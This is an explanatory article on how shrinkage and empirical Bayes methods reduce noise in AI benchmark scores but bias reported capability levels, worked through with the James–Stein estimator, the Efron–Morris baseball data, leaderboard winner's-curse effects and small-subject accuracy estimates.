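# Shrinkage of noisy capability estimates: when denoising evaluation scores biases the reported level of AI model performance

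## What a benchmark score estimates and how noise enters it

In statistics, shrinkage means moving a noisy estimate part of the way toward another value, such as the average of many similar estimates. The best-known example is the James–Stein estimator of 1961, which has a smaller expected total error than the raw averages for three or more quantities estimated together. People who evaluate AI models also use shrinkage, often under other names. Because raw benchmark scores vary from one evaluation to the next, they pull them toward a common value, a fitted curve or neighbouring measurements. The adjusted scores are usually closer to the truth overall, but they can be systematically too high or too low. This bias misleads readers who want to know how capable a model is, and not only whether it beats another model.

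A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. A run is one attempt by a model at an item, or one pass through the whole benchmark. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next even if nothing else has changed. The raw score is the plain average of the results the evaluator observed. The true score is the average the model would get with unlimited runs.

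The result of unlimited runs depends on which items are included. Sometimes only the listed items matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. More often the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on the wider population of similar items, of which the benchmark holds a sample. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of 2026 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls accuracy on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the population "generalized accuracy". The same raw score can estimate either, but the margin of error differs between the two.

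### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Imagine repeating an entire evaluation many times. The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over those repetitions and the true score. Its variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own average. The square root of that variance is the standard error. Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true score, and it combines the other two. Write T for the estimate, m for its average over the repetitions and θ for the true score. Then:

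T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)². Over many repetitions T − m averages out to zero while m − θ stays constant, so the middle term vanishes. This leaves:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

A method that removes two units of variance and adds one unit of squared bias counts as an improvement in mean squared error. Whether it helps the person reading the score depends on how they use the score.

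### Noise from items and noise from runs

The standard early treatment for language models is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the items as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population and splits the variance of the raw score in two. One part comes from differences between items, since another draw would contain easier or harder ones. The other comes from differences between runs on the same item. With N items and K runs of each:

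variance of the raw score = (item variance + run variance / K) / N

In an example benchmark of 200 items, a model solves each item in one half 90% of the time and each item in the other half 50% of the time, so its true score is 70%. Each item's success rate is 0.2 away from that mean, so the item variance is 0.2² = 0.04. A single pass-or-fail attempt at an item with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easier items, 0.25 for the harder ones, and 0.17 on average. With these numbers, the formula gives the standard errors below, in percentage points. The item variance drops out for the fixed list.

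| Runs per item | Standard error for new items of the same kind | Standard error for these same 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 | 0 |

The 1.4 points of error that repeated runs cannot remove arise because a fresh draw of 200 items seldom contains exactly 100 of each sort. The count is typically off by about seven, and each hard item that replaces an easy one lowers the score by 0.2 points. Only adding more items reduces this error. If the evaluator spent the same 1,600 attempts on 1,600 different items, one run each, the standard error would be 1.15 points instead of 1.75.

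Using that 1.15 for the eight-run evaluation as well would mean treating all 1,600 answers as independent. That figure would be too small for new items and too large for the fixed list. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this mistake on real data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems under two prompts. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

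The share of noise that comes from variation between runs differs a lot across benchmarks. In the invented example, unlimited runs cut the standard error by more than half. In Zhou and colleagues' data, they would cut it by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because on nearly 80% of the problems a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Their models also ran at a fairly low temperature, which makes word choice less random. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one mid-range model attempted 32 test points five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, which are the kind of items where extra runs help reduce noise.

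Scores also vary more between runs on small benchmarks. In *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a group of Arabic-centred models, almost 90% of results moved by less than one point across three runs, but on a benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings.

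### What Miller and Wang recommend

Miller recommends that evaluators publish a standard error beside each score and, where items come in groups, compute it by group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, grouping by passage tripled the standard error. Miller also recommends running each item several times, until the variance between runs is small compared with the variance between items. If the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two runs remove a third of the total variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. Where the model answers in a single word, the evaluator can skip sampling and use the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

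Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to quiet the noise. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false items spread evenly between one third and 100%. Its true score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every item right whose success rate was above one half, and the score becomes 75%. Bjarnason and colleagues saw a larger shift, in the other direction, in a real agent. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point both times. The change moved the level by 11 points and did nothing for the noise. (Strictly, 20.4% is a fair estimate of how the agent does at temperature zero. It becomes a biased one when someone uses it to describe the agent at its normal setting.)

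Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses millions of item-level results to measure run noise and item noise. Comparing models in pairs on the same items, Wang finds that run noise is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, it was around twice the item noise. Averaging over runs therefore makes comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest gap that an evaluator can reliably detect from 12 points to between 2 and 4. Wang would like benchmark builders to measure these noise levels once and publish them, so that others need not repeat the analysis.

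This appears to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that runs contribute little. Pairing probably explains most of the difference. Two similar models do poorly on the same items, so a difficult draw lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the gap between them, but it still affects each model's own score. In the example above, two models with identical success rates on every item would show no item noise in their difference, yet each one's level would still carry the full 1.4 points.

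### Averaging and borrowing

Averaging more runs of the same items lowers the variance without changing the expected score. Taking the majority answer over many runs can change it. If a model is right 60% of the time on every item, majority voting pushes its score toward 100%, as Wang notes, while the plain average stays at 60%.

Extra runs cost money, and they never remove item noise. The alternative is to borrow: to let results from other items, other models or other dates influence the estimate. In its simplest form:

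shrunk score = target + w × (raw score − target)

The evaluator pulls the score toward a value called the target, and the retained weight, w, is the share of the original distance from the target that remains. If the model in the earlier example has a true score of 70% and the target is the 60% average of comparable models, then with w = 0.9 the shrunk score averages 69%, a bias of one point. Its variance falls from 10.5 squared points to 8.5. Adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of 9.5, which is lower than the raw score's 10.5.

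If the model gets eight runs per item and w stays at 0.9, the raw score has a variance of 3.1. The shrunk score has a variance of 2.5 plus the same one point of squared bias, so its mean squared error is 3.5, worse than the raw score's. The extra runs reduced the variance but not the bias. A sensible method raises w as the noise falls, but its estimates are still too low on average for models above the target and too high for models below it. Repeating the evaluation does not reveal this bias, because every repetition is biased in the same direction.

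Borrowing can also happen through the choice of items. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) used weaker models' results to find items that did little to separate good models from bad, and dropped up to 20% of each benchmark. This modestly reduced the standard error of stronger models' scores, but the scores themselves drifted. Madaan and colleagues judged that the drift might be acceptable for comparing models, but could lead anyone reading the absolute score to overestimate capabilities.

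### Log-odds and the S-shaped curve

Much of the borrowing in AI evaluation runs through a curve. Success rates are awkward to model directly because they cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so statisticians convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. On this scale a simple model is enough:

log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

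Converted back to percentages, this is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The slope sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. This is the simplest form of item response theory, a method from human testing that *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025) applies to language models.

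With a slope of 1, the harder items in the running example have a difficulty equal to the model's ability, and the easier ones lie 2.2 units below it. Raising the ability by one unit increases the success rates from 50% to 73% and from 90% to 96%, which lifts the score from 70% to about 85%. A second unit adds only about nine points. Averaging log-odds instead of success rates can also shift the level by accident. The two original log-odds average 1.1, which converts back to 75%, not 70%. Because the curve is not a straight line, an estimate that is unbiased on one scale can be biased on the other.

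The curve offers precision in return, since every item and every model helps to estimate the item difficulties. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the guidance behind the NIST overview, uses a related family of models to estimate item difficulty and split the variance into its parts. NIST reports that, in tests on 22 language models, this approach gave similar scores to simple averages but with narrower error bars, provided that the statistical model fits the data well. A poor fit can bias the estimates.

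### Why the level matters as well as the rank

Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80, and an evaluator shrinks the scores toward 70 with w = 0.9. The scores become 61, 70 and 79, and the ranking stays the same. But if the models came out a year apart, the estimated rate of progress falls from ten points a year to nine. And if someone had set a limit at 80, the best model no longer reaches it.

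People draw both sorts of conclusion. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its report *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a jump from about 153 to about 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, between two models released two months apart in 2026. If the later score were two points lower, the jump would be a quarter smaller, though the newer model would still lead. Forecasts build on such rates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, starts from METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3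 times. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, perhaps less than a year away.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which a unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere. Without such a scale, one cannot call a gain large or small. If Lewis is right, removing the bias from a score would not by itself make a growth rate meaningful. Thresholds are less exposed to this objection, because a limit needs only a fixed point on an agreed measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers already name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which laboratories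 would adopt "common limits" on measured quantities and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A model just over such a limit would pass if shrinkage pulled its score just under it.

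## The James–Stein estimator, worked through on the batting averages of 18 players

The argument for accepting such a bias goes back to a theorem about estimating several averages at once. Suppose each average is measured once, with independent, normally distributed noise of known standard error σ. The obvious estimate of each average is its own measurement. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that for three or more averages another method has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. No method does this for one or two averages. Stein had at first believed that no method could do so for three or more either, and in the paper he thanks John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to change his mind.

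### The two formulas

Stein's first version was not ready for practical use. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula. It moves N raw scores, one per group, toward a target chosen before seeing the data, in the way described earlier. The retained weight is:

w = 1 − (N − 2)σ² / S

S is the sum of the squared distances between the raw scores and the target. If the raw scores lie far from the target, S is large and w is close to 1, so the formula changes the scores very little. If they lie about as close to the target as noise alone would put them, w is close to zero. With two groups, N − 2 is zero, so the raw scores stay as they are.

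The gain is largest when the target equals every group's true value. The expected total squared error is then 2σ², however many groups there are, compared with Nσ² for the raw scores. As the true values move away from the target, the expected error rises toward Nσ² but never reaches it.

Often there is no natural target. The evaluator can then use the average of the raw scores as the target, with:

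w = 1 − (N − 3)σ² / S

S now measures squared distances from the group average. Estimating the target raises the minimum number of groups for the guarantee by one, to four. In both formulas, w can be negative if S is very small, which would push every score past the target. Statisticians usually replace a negative w with zero, which lowers the expected error further.

### Why pulling scores together helps

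Each raw score is unbiased, but the raw scores are more spread out than the true scores. If the true scores have standard deviation τ and the noise has standard error σ, the raw scores have variance τ² + σ². With τ and σ both equal to 5 points, the raw scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A group's very high raw score is usually due partly to luck. In Stein's geometric version, the raw scores are the coordinates of a single point in a space of many dimensions. That point almost certainly lies farther from the target than the true point does, so it makes sense to pull it toward the target.

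How far to pull follows from a short calculation. Let d be a group's true distance from the target and e its noise. The shrunk score puts the group at w(d + e), so its error is:

w(d + e) − d = we − (1 − w)d

Squaring this and averaging over groups and noise gives w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ². The w²σ² is variance and the rest is squared bias. Raising w increases the variance and reduces the bias, and the sum is smallest when:

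w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

At that value the average squared error per group is wσ². With τ = σ, w is 0.5 and shrinkage halves the error.

An evaluator often has a good estimate of σ but does not know τ, and can estimate it from the spread of the raw scores, which reflects τ² + σ². If the true scores are normally distributed, (N − 3)/S is on average equal to 1/(τ² + σ²), and substituting it into the formula for w gives the James–Stein formula for shrinking toward the group average. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it takes the target and the retained weight from the data instead of from prior beliefs. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* calculates how much not knowing τ increases the expected error. For ten groups with τ = σ and a fixed target, the expected error is 20% above the best possible and 40% below that of the raw scores.

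Unlike the calculation, the theorem does not assume that the true scores cluster around the target. Efron gives a short proof using the identity behind Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For the fixed target, the expected total squared error equals Nσ² minus the average of (N − 2)²σ⁴/S. With three or more groups, the subtracted term is always positive, so a badly chosen target makes the gain small but cannot turn it into an expected loss.

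However, shrunk scores are too close together. With τ = σ = 5, the standard deviation is 5 points for the true scores but 3.5 for the shrunk scores. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a chapter by Efron and Trevor Hastie, notes that shrinking by the square root of w would restore the right spread but increase the errors. In this example, the average squared error would rise from 12.5 to 14.6. So a table of shrunk scores understates the typical gap between strong and weak models, even when every score is the best available guess.

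### The baseball data

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) contains the best-known test. A baseball player's batting average is his hits divided by his official turns at bat, or at-bats. Efron and Morris took 18 major-league players who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their averages for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter, which made the test harder for shrinkage. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats in either of two weeks. The rest of the season gave about 370 more at-bats per player, enough for the average over them to stand in for the true score.

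The calculation is easiest to follow on the plain scale, as in Efron's chapter. The 18 players averaged .265 over their first 45 at-bats. A success rate of .265 measured over 45 attempts has a variance of .265 × .735 / 45 = .0043, so σ is .066. The squared distances of the 18 averages from .265 add up to .0824. This gives:

w = 1 − 15 × .00433 / .0824 = 0.21

The implied true spread between players, τ, is about .034, half the size of the noise, so most of the differences between players in those first weeks were luck. Clemente had 18 hits, an average of .400. His shrunk score is .265 + 0.21 × .135, or about .294.

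| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk score | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .230 |
| Scott | .222 | .256 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |

Across the 18 players, the total squared error of the shrunk scores was 28% of that of the raw scores. The typical error fell from about .065 to about .034.

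Efron and Morris first converted the averages to an arcsine scale, on which the noise is nearly the same for every player and σ is close to 1. On that scale, the raw scores had a total squared error of 17.56, about what noise alone should produce with 18 players, and the shrunk scores had 5.01. Tukey had predicted at a meeting in 1972 that shrinkage would reduce the error by no more than 10% in practical problems. Shrinkage brought 15 of the 18 estimates closer to the truth. It made the estimates worse for Swoboda and Rodriguez, whose early averages were almost right, and very slightly worse for Clemente. Clemente's shrunk score, converted back to a batting average, was .290, which was .056 too low, while his raw score had been .054 too high.

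Clemente's raw score was too high because he had a lucky month, which will not happen every time. To see what would happen over many seasons, Efron and Hastie used a partly artificial version of the data with 90 at-bats per player. They treated each player's average for the rest of the season as his true average and simulated 1,000 season starts. Shrinkage again lowered the total error, and it made the estimates more accurate for all but the two best and two worst hitters. All 1,000 of Clemente's shrunk scores were below his true average of .346, and his typical error rose from .049 to .077.

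### Who pays for the lower total

The same algebra that gives the best w also gives the price for each group. For a group whose true score is d points from the target, the noise averages out over repeated evaluations and the bias is:

bias = (w − 1) × d

Its own mean squared error is w²σ² + (1 − w)²d², compared with σ² for the raw score. Shrinkage makes this group's error worse when (1 − w)²d² is larger than (1 − w²)σ². Dividing by (1 − w)² and taking the square root gives the distance at which that happens:

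|d| > σ√((1 + w)/(1 − w))

With τ = σ = 5 points and w = 0.5, the limit is 5 × √3, or 8.7 points. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error.

| True distance above the average | Average bias after shrinkage | Typical error, raw | Typical error, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 8.7 | −4.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | −5.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

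The bias starts well before the limit. Shrinkage makes the estimates for a group 5 points above average more accurate, but it also makes the group's reported level 2.5 points too low on average, which can't be seen from the mean squared error alone.

If the true scores follow a bell curve, about one group in twelve lies more than 8.7 points from the mean in this example. In general, with the best w, the limit is τ√(1 + 1/w), which is always more than 1.4 standard deviations of the true scores, so no more than about one group in six can lose accuracy. Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, found something close to this in 17 Facebook experiments, which compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message. They treated the measured results as the truth and simulated smaller experiments from them. Shrinkage cut the total squared error by about 15% on average.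 Between 85% and 90% of the versions gained accuracy, and those that lost it were almost all at the extremes.

Shrinkage can greatly increase the error for a single group. Stein considered the case where one true value is far from the target and all the others equal it. When the number of groups, n, is large, the outlier's squared error can reach about n/4 times that of its raw score, as much as all the other groups' errors combined. Stein thought this might be "intolerable" for some purposes and suggested splitting large collections into smaller ones before shrinking. Efron shows a milder case in a simulation with ten groups, nine of them within two standard errors of the target and one four standard errors away. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1 but nearly doubled the outlier's error.

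Efron and Morris recommend shrinking as usual but never moving a score by more than a set amount. With a cap of 0.68σ, the expected squared error for any one of the 18 players is at most 1.5 times that of the raw score, down from 4.6 times without the cap, and the method keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error. Clemente's estimate becomes .351, very near his actual .346. Because the raw score is unbiased, the cap also limits the bias. An evaluator who worries about biasing the top model's score can choose in advance how far shrinkage may lower it.

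### The group average

Equal shrinkage toward the observed group average lowers the high scores and raises the low ones but leaves the average unchanged, because the distances from the average add up to zero and still do after each is multiplied by w. In Efron's version of the baseball data, the 18 players' raw and shrunk scores both average .265. An evaluator who reports only the average of a whole set of models can therefore shrink the scores this way without changing that average.

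Shrinking scores toward a target fixed in advance moves their average toward that target. If the group average is 60, the target is 50 and w is 0.9, the average of the shrunk scores is 59. The direction of the shift can depend on whether the evaluator shrinks accuracy or error rate. For a model with 70% accuracy, shrinking accuracy toward zero with w = 0.9 lowers it to 63%. Shrinking the error rate toward zero with the same w lowers the error rate from 30% to 27%, which raises accuracy to 73%.

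Unequal weights can also change the average. Suppose three groups score 50, 60 and 70, and the evaluator trusts the top score least because it is based on the fewest items. With retained weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the shrunk scores are 51, 60 and 65, and their average falls from 60 to 58.7.

The mean also changes when the evaluator shrinks scores on a nonlinear scale, such as log-odds, and then converts them back. Shrinking success rates of 50% and 90% halfway toward their mean log-odds gives 63% and 84%, which raises the mean from 70% to 73.6%. Efron and Morris shrank their players' scores on an arcsine scale. This kept the mean the same on that scale, but when the scores are converted back to batting averages, their mean is .263 instead of .265.

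### When the raw score is the biased one

So far the raw scores have been unbiased and shrinkage has introduced the error, but a raw score picked out because it is high is biased upward. Suppose ten models are equally good and an evaluator measures each once. Each raw score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above their shared true score, or 4.6 points if the standard error is 3 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Shrinkage corrects most of it, because ten scores that differ only by noise give a w close to zero.

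When the models differ in true ability, part of the winner's lead is real. With τ = σ = 5, the highest of ten raw scores is on average 10.9 points above the group's true average, but that model's true score is only 5.4 points above it. Shrinking the raw score with w = 0.5 gives an estimate 5.4 points above the group's average, which is correct on average.

This is consistent with the table above, in which shrinkage made the best groups look too weak, because the two results answer different questions. Models with a *true* score 10 points above the mean have raw scores that average 10 points above it and shrunk scores that average 5 points above it. Models with a *raw* score 10 points above the mean have true scores that average 5 points above it, which matches their shrunk scores. A reader who picks the top model on a leaderboard is selecting by raw score and should expect that score to be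 too high, but one who already knows from other evidence that a model is exceptional, as baseball fans knew about Clemente, should expect its shrunk score to be too low.

Dimmery and colleagues recommend shrinkage partly because companies run such experiments to find the best version of a message, and the measured effect of the version that scores highest is more likely to be an overestimate.

AI developers can benefit from the winner's curse by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They found that some developers could test many versions privately and choose which to make public. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

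*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes submitting two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena's leaderboard to show that noise alone can produce an advantage. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is not meaningful. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes the higher of two statistically equal scores still gains on average.

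How much developers gain is less certain. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper reports it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that the size of the effect depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises the best score by about 11 points. The identical copies allow a rough check. If their published margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was a little under 11 points. The best of ten such copies would then score about 16 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21. LMArena's figure fits a standard error of about 5, which more votes per version would give. It therefore seems plausible that luck alone gives an advantage of 10 to 20 points, but not 100.

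Anything beyond that has to come from real differences between the versions. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. Choosing the better version is ordinary product development, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help with it. Only the part of the lead due to luck biases the published score.

LMArena also points out that the effect of luck shrinks after release, because the site keeps collecting votes. If fresh votes make up half the total, half of the bias is left. When a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena now plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. On a fixed benchmark, new runs would average out a lucky run, but if the chosen version did well because the items happened to suit it, it will do well on them again.

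Versions of the same model also tend to fail on the same items, so picking the best one gains less from luck than it would if their scores were independent. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how large a lead over a rival must be to count as evidence when the developer may have picked the best of several versions. In their scenarios, 27 related versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. The right figure depends on how strongly the versions' scores are correlated, which outsiders cannot observe. Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six benchmarks. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if no developer had picked the best of several versions.

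Readers of a leaderboard cannot apply the James–Stein correction to such cases, because computing the target and w requires the scores of the losing versions, which the developer keeps private. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish the results of every version tested. This would make the contest fairer and let readers estimate how much of a winner's lead is luck.

### Is total error the right thing to minimise?

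The theorem concerns the sum of the squared errors. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson consider whether anyone should care about that sum. They imagine two people with the same data on the same three quantities. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants the smallest total error, so she shrinks the averages, while Mr. One-at-a-Timer cares about each quantity for its own sake and keeps the raw averages. Vassend and colleagues argue that neither has made a mistake, because the best estimate depends on both the evidence and what the person wants from the estimate. They call this view holistic pragmatism.

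According to Vassend and colleagues, the econometrician Aris Spanos would reject every biased estimator on the ground that an estimate should aim only at the truth. They reply that with limited data no method is likely to hit the true value exactly, so it is reasonable to prefer one that comes closer on average. This is a good defence of shrinkage for someone who wants a whole table of scores to be as accurate as possible, but a weaker one for someone who needs one particular score.

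Bayesians, who update prior beliefs on evidence, raise another objection. The theorem holds even for quantities that have nothing to do with each other. If the share of foreign cars in Chicago is added to the 18 batting averages, shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common average still lowers the expected total error. If 40% of the cars in the sample are foreign, shrinkage pulls that figure down toward the players' average of about 27%. But someone who recorded the 60% of domestic cars instead would pull that figure down too, and the two estimates contradict each other because they add up to less than 100%. A Bayesian who thinks that cars and baseball are unrelated would not let one affect the other. Vassend and colleagues accept that the conflict is real.

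The conflict is milder for AI benchmarks. Models tested on the same benchmark are comparable, often share methods and training data, and have scores in a similar range, so shrinking their scores toward each other can express a sensible belief about them. The case for shrinkage is weaker when an evaluator combines a coding score, a biology score and a refusal rate just because the formula allows it.

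If the true values are close enough together, shrinkage makes every estimate more accurate, and Vassend and colleagues say that one then objectively ought to shrink. By the limit derived above, with w = 0.5, every true value must lie within 1.7 standard errors of the target. When some lie farther out, shrinkage can reduce the total error while making those estimates worse, so the decision depends on what the scores are for. An organisation that ranks 100 models can reasonably accept a larger error on two of them. A regulator who checks whether one model has crossed a safety limit is in Mr. One-at-a-Timer's position, and 98 more accurate scores don't help if that model is one of the other two. Squared error also counts an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, which is rarely true for a safety limit.

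Vassend and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who knows in advance which players are outstanding can leave them out of the shrinkage. On AI benchmarks, the newest and largest models are the obvious candidates. Efron's chapter also describes shrinking toward a fitted line instead of a single average. In its medical example, kidney function declines with age, so each person's result moves toward the typical value for that age. For AI models, release date could replace age, so a new model's score would no longer shrink toward the average of its weaker predecessors. But if progress has recently sped up, a straight line fitted to the older models will be too low for the newest ones, and shrinking toward it will still understate their level.

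## Accuracy on narrow subjects with few questions

A large question set rarely covers its subjects evenly. It may have 400 questions on general medicine and ten on a rare disease, and a doctor who treats the rare disease cares about those ten. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether shrinkage gives better estimates of a language model's accuracy on subjects with so few questions.

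Their method comes from small area estimation, which statistical agencies use to produce figures for towns and counties where a national survey reached only a few households. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot adapted the James–Stein method to estimate incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 people.

### Three estimates for each subject

The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy on a subject is its raw score on that subject's items. This estimate is unbiased, but for a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with ten items and 2.3 points with 400.

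Another option is to predict the subject's score from results on other subjects. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a regression whose inputs were a numerical summary of the questions' text, the model's average confidence in its answers, and labels for the model and the task. Such a prediction varies less than a raw score from ten questions, but it is biased for any subject that differs from the others in ways the inputs do not capture.

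The empirical Bayes estimate combines the two. It shrinks the raw score toward the prediction and gives each subject its own retained weight:

w = A / (A + σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance of that subject's raw score, and A is the variance of the true scores around their predictions. The formula is the same as the earlier one for equal groups, except that σ² now differs between subjects. To estimate A, Fogliato and colleagues take the squared gap between each raw score and its prediction, subtract σ², and average over all subjects. If the average is negative, they use zero. They fit the regression on half the subjects and apply it to the other half, then swap, so that no subject's own result influences its prediction.

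Suppose the regression predicts 70% for two subjects, and true scores typically lie about 10 points from their predictions, so A = 0.1² = 0.01. At a 70% success rate, the score on one item has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

- With 10 items, σ² = 0.21 / 10 = 0.021, so w = 0.01 / 0.031 = 0.32.
- With 400 items, σ² = 0.21 / 400 = 0.0005, so w = 0.01 / 0.0105 = 0.95.

If the model gets half the items right in each subject, its shrunk scores are 63.5% on the small subject and 51% on the large one. The two weights in the mix are equal when a subject has 21 items.

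The example uses the same variance per item for both subjects. Fogliato and colleagues instead estimate it from each subject's raw score, which is unreliable when that score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers all ten items correctly, the estimated noise is zero, w is 1, and the reported score stays at 100%, although a perfect score on ten items is often partly luck.

### What the experiments found

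Fogliato and colleagues used twelve multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, HellaSwag, MedMCQA and part of BIG-bench. Eight were already divided into subjects or tasks, and for the other four the researchers grouped items with similar text. They tested four small open models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2b, Phi-3-Mini and OpenLLaMA-3B. They drew 1,000 smaller samples and compared the estimates from those samples with each model's result on the full dataset, which they treated as the truth.

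On average, the mean squared error of the empirical Bayes estimates was 30% lower than that of the raw scores and 20% lower than that of the regression predictions. The gain over the raw scores shrank slowly as the number of items per subject increased. In the median dataset, the error was 19% lower with ten items per subject and 14% lower with 50. The error of the regression predictions was 10% lower than that of the raw scores with ten items but 52% higher with 50.

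The method did not always help. On BIG-bench tasks where the model had to write the exact answer, its mean squared error was 1.6 thousandths, against 1.0 for the raw scores and 19.5 for the regression. The mix therefore avoided most, but not all, of the error from a bad target. In two further tests on tables of data about people, with fewer than ten subgroups each, the regression alone did better than the mix. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few subgroups to fit the regression and estimate A well.

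They also removed the regression's inputs one at a time. Removing the model labels or the confidence scores increased the error most, while removing the text summaries or task labels made little difference. The predictions for any one model were nearly the same across tasks, so in practice the method mostly pulled each subject's estimate toward the model's own general level, much as James–Stein shrinkage pulls players' estimates toward the group average.

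### How a weak subject disappears

Pulling a subject score toward the model's general level is a problem when the model is unusually weak or strong on that subject. Suppose a model has a predicted score of 70% but a true score of only 50% on questions about safe drug doses. With A = 0.01 as before, its average reported score depends on how many of these questions the benchmark has.

| Items on the subject | Retained weight | Average reported score | Bias in points |
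|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 63.5% | +13.5 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 55.9% | +5.9 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 53.5% | +3.5 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 51.0% | +1.0 |

The mean squared error again does not reveal the bias. With ten items, the typical error on this subject is 15.8 points for the raw score and 14.5 for the shrunk score, so shrinkage is a small improvement by this measure even though the shrunk score is too high in nearly every evaluation.

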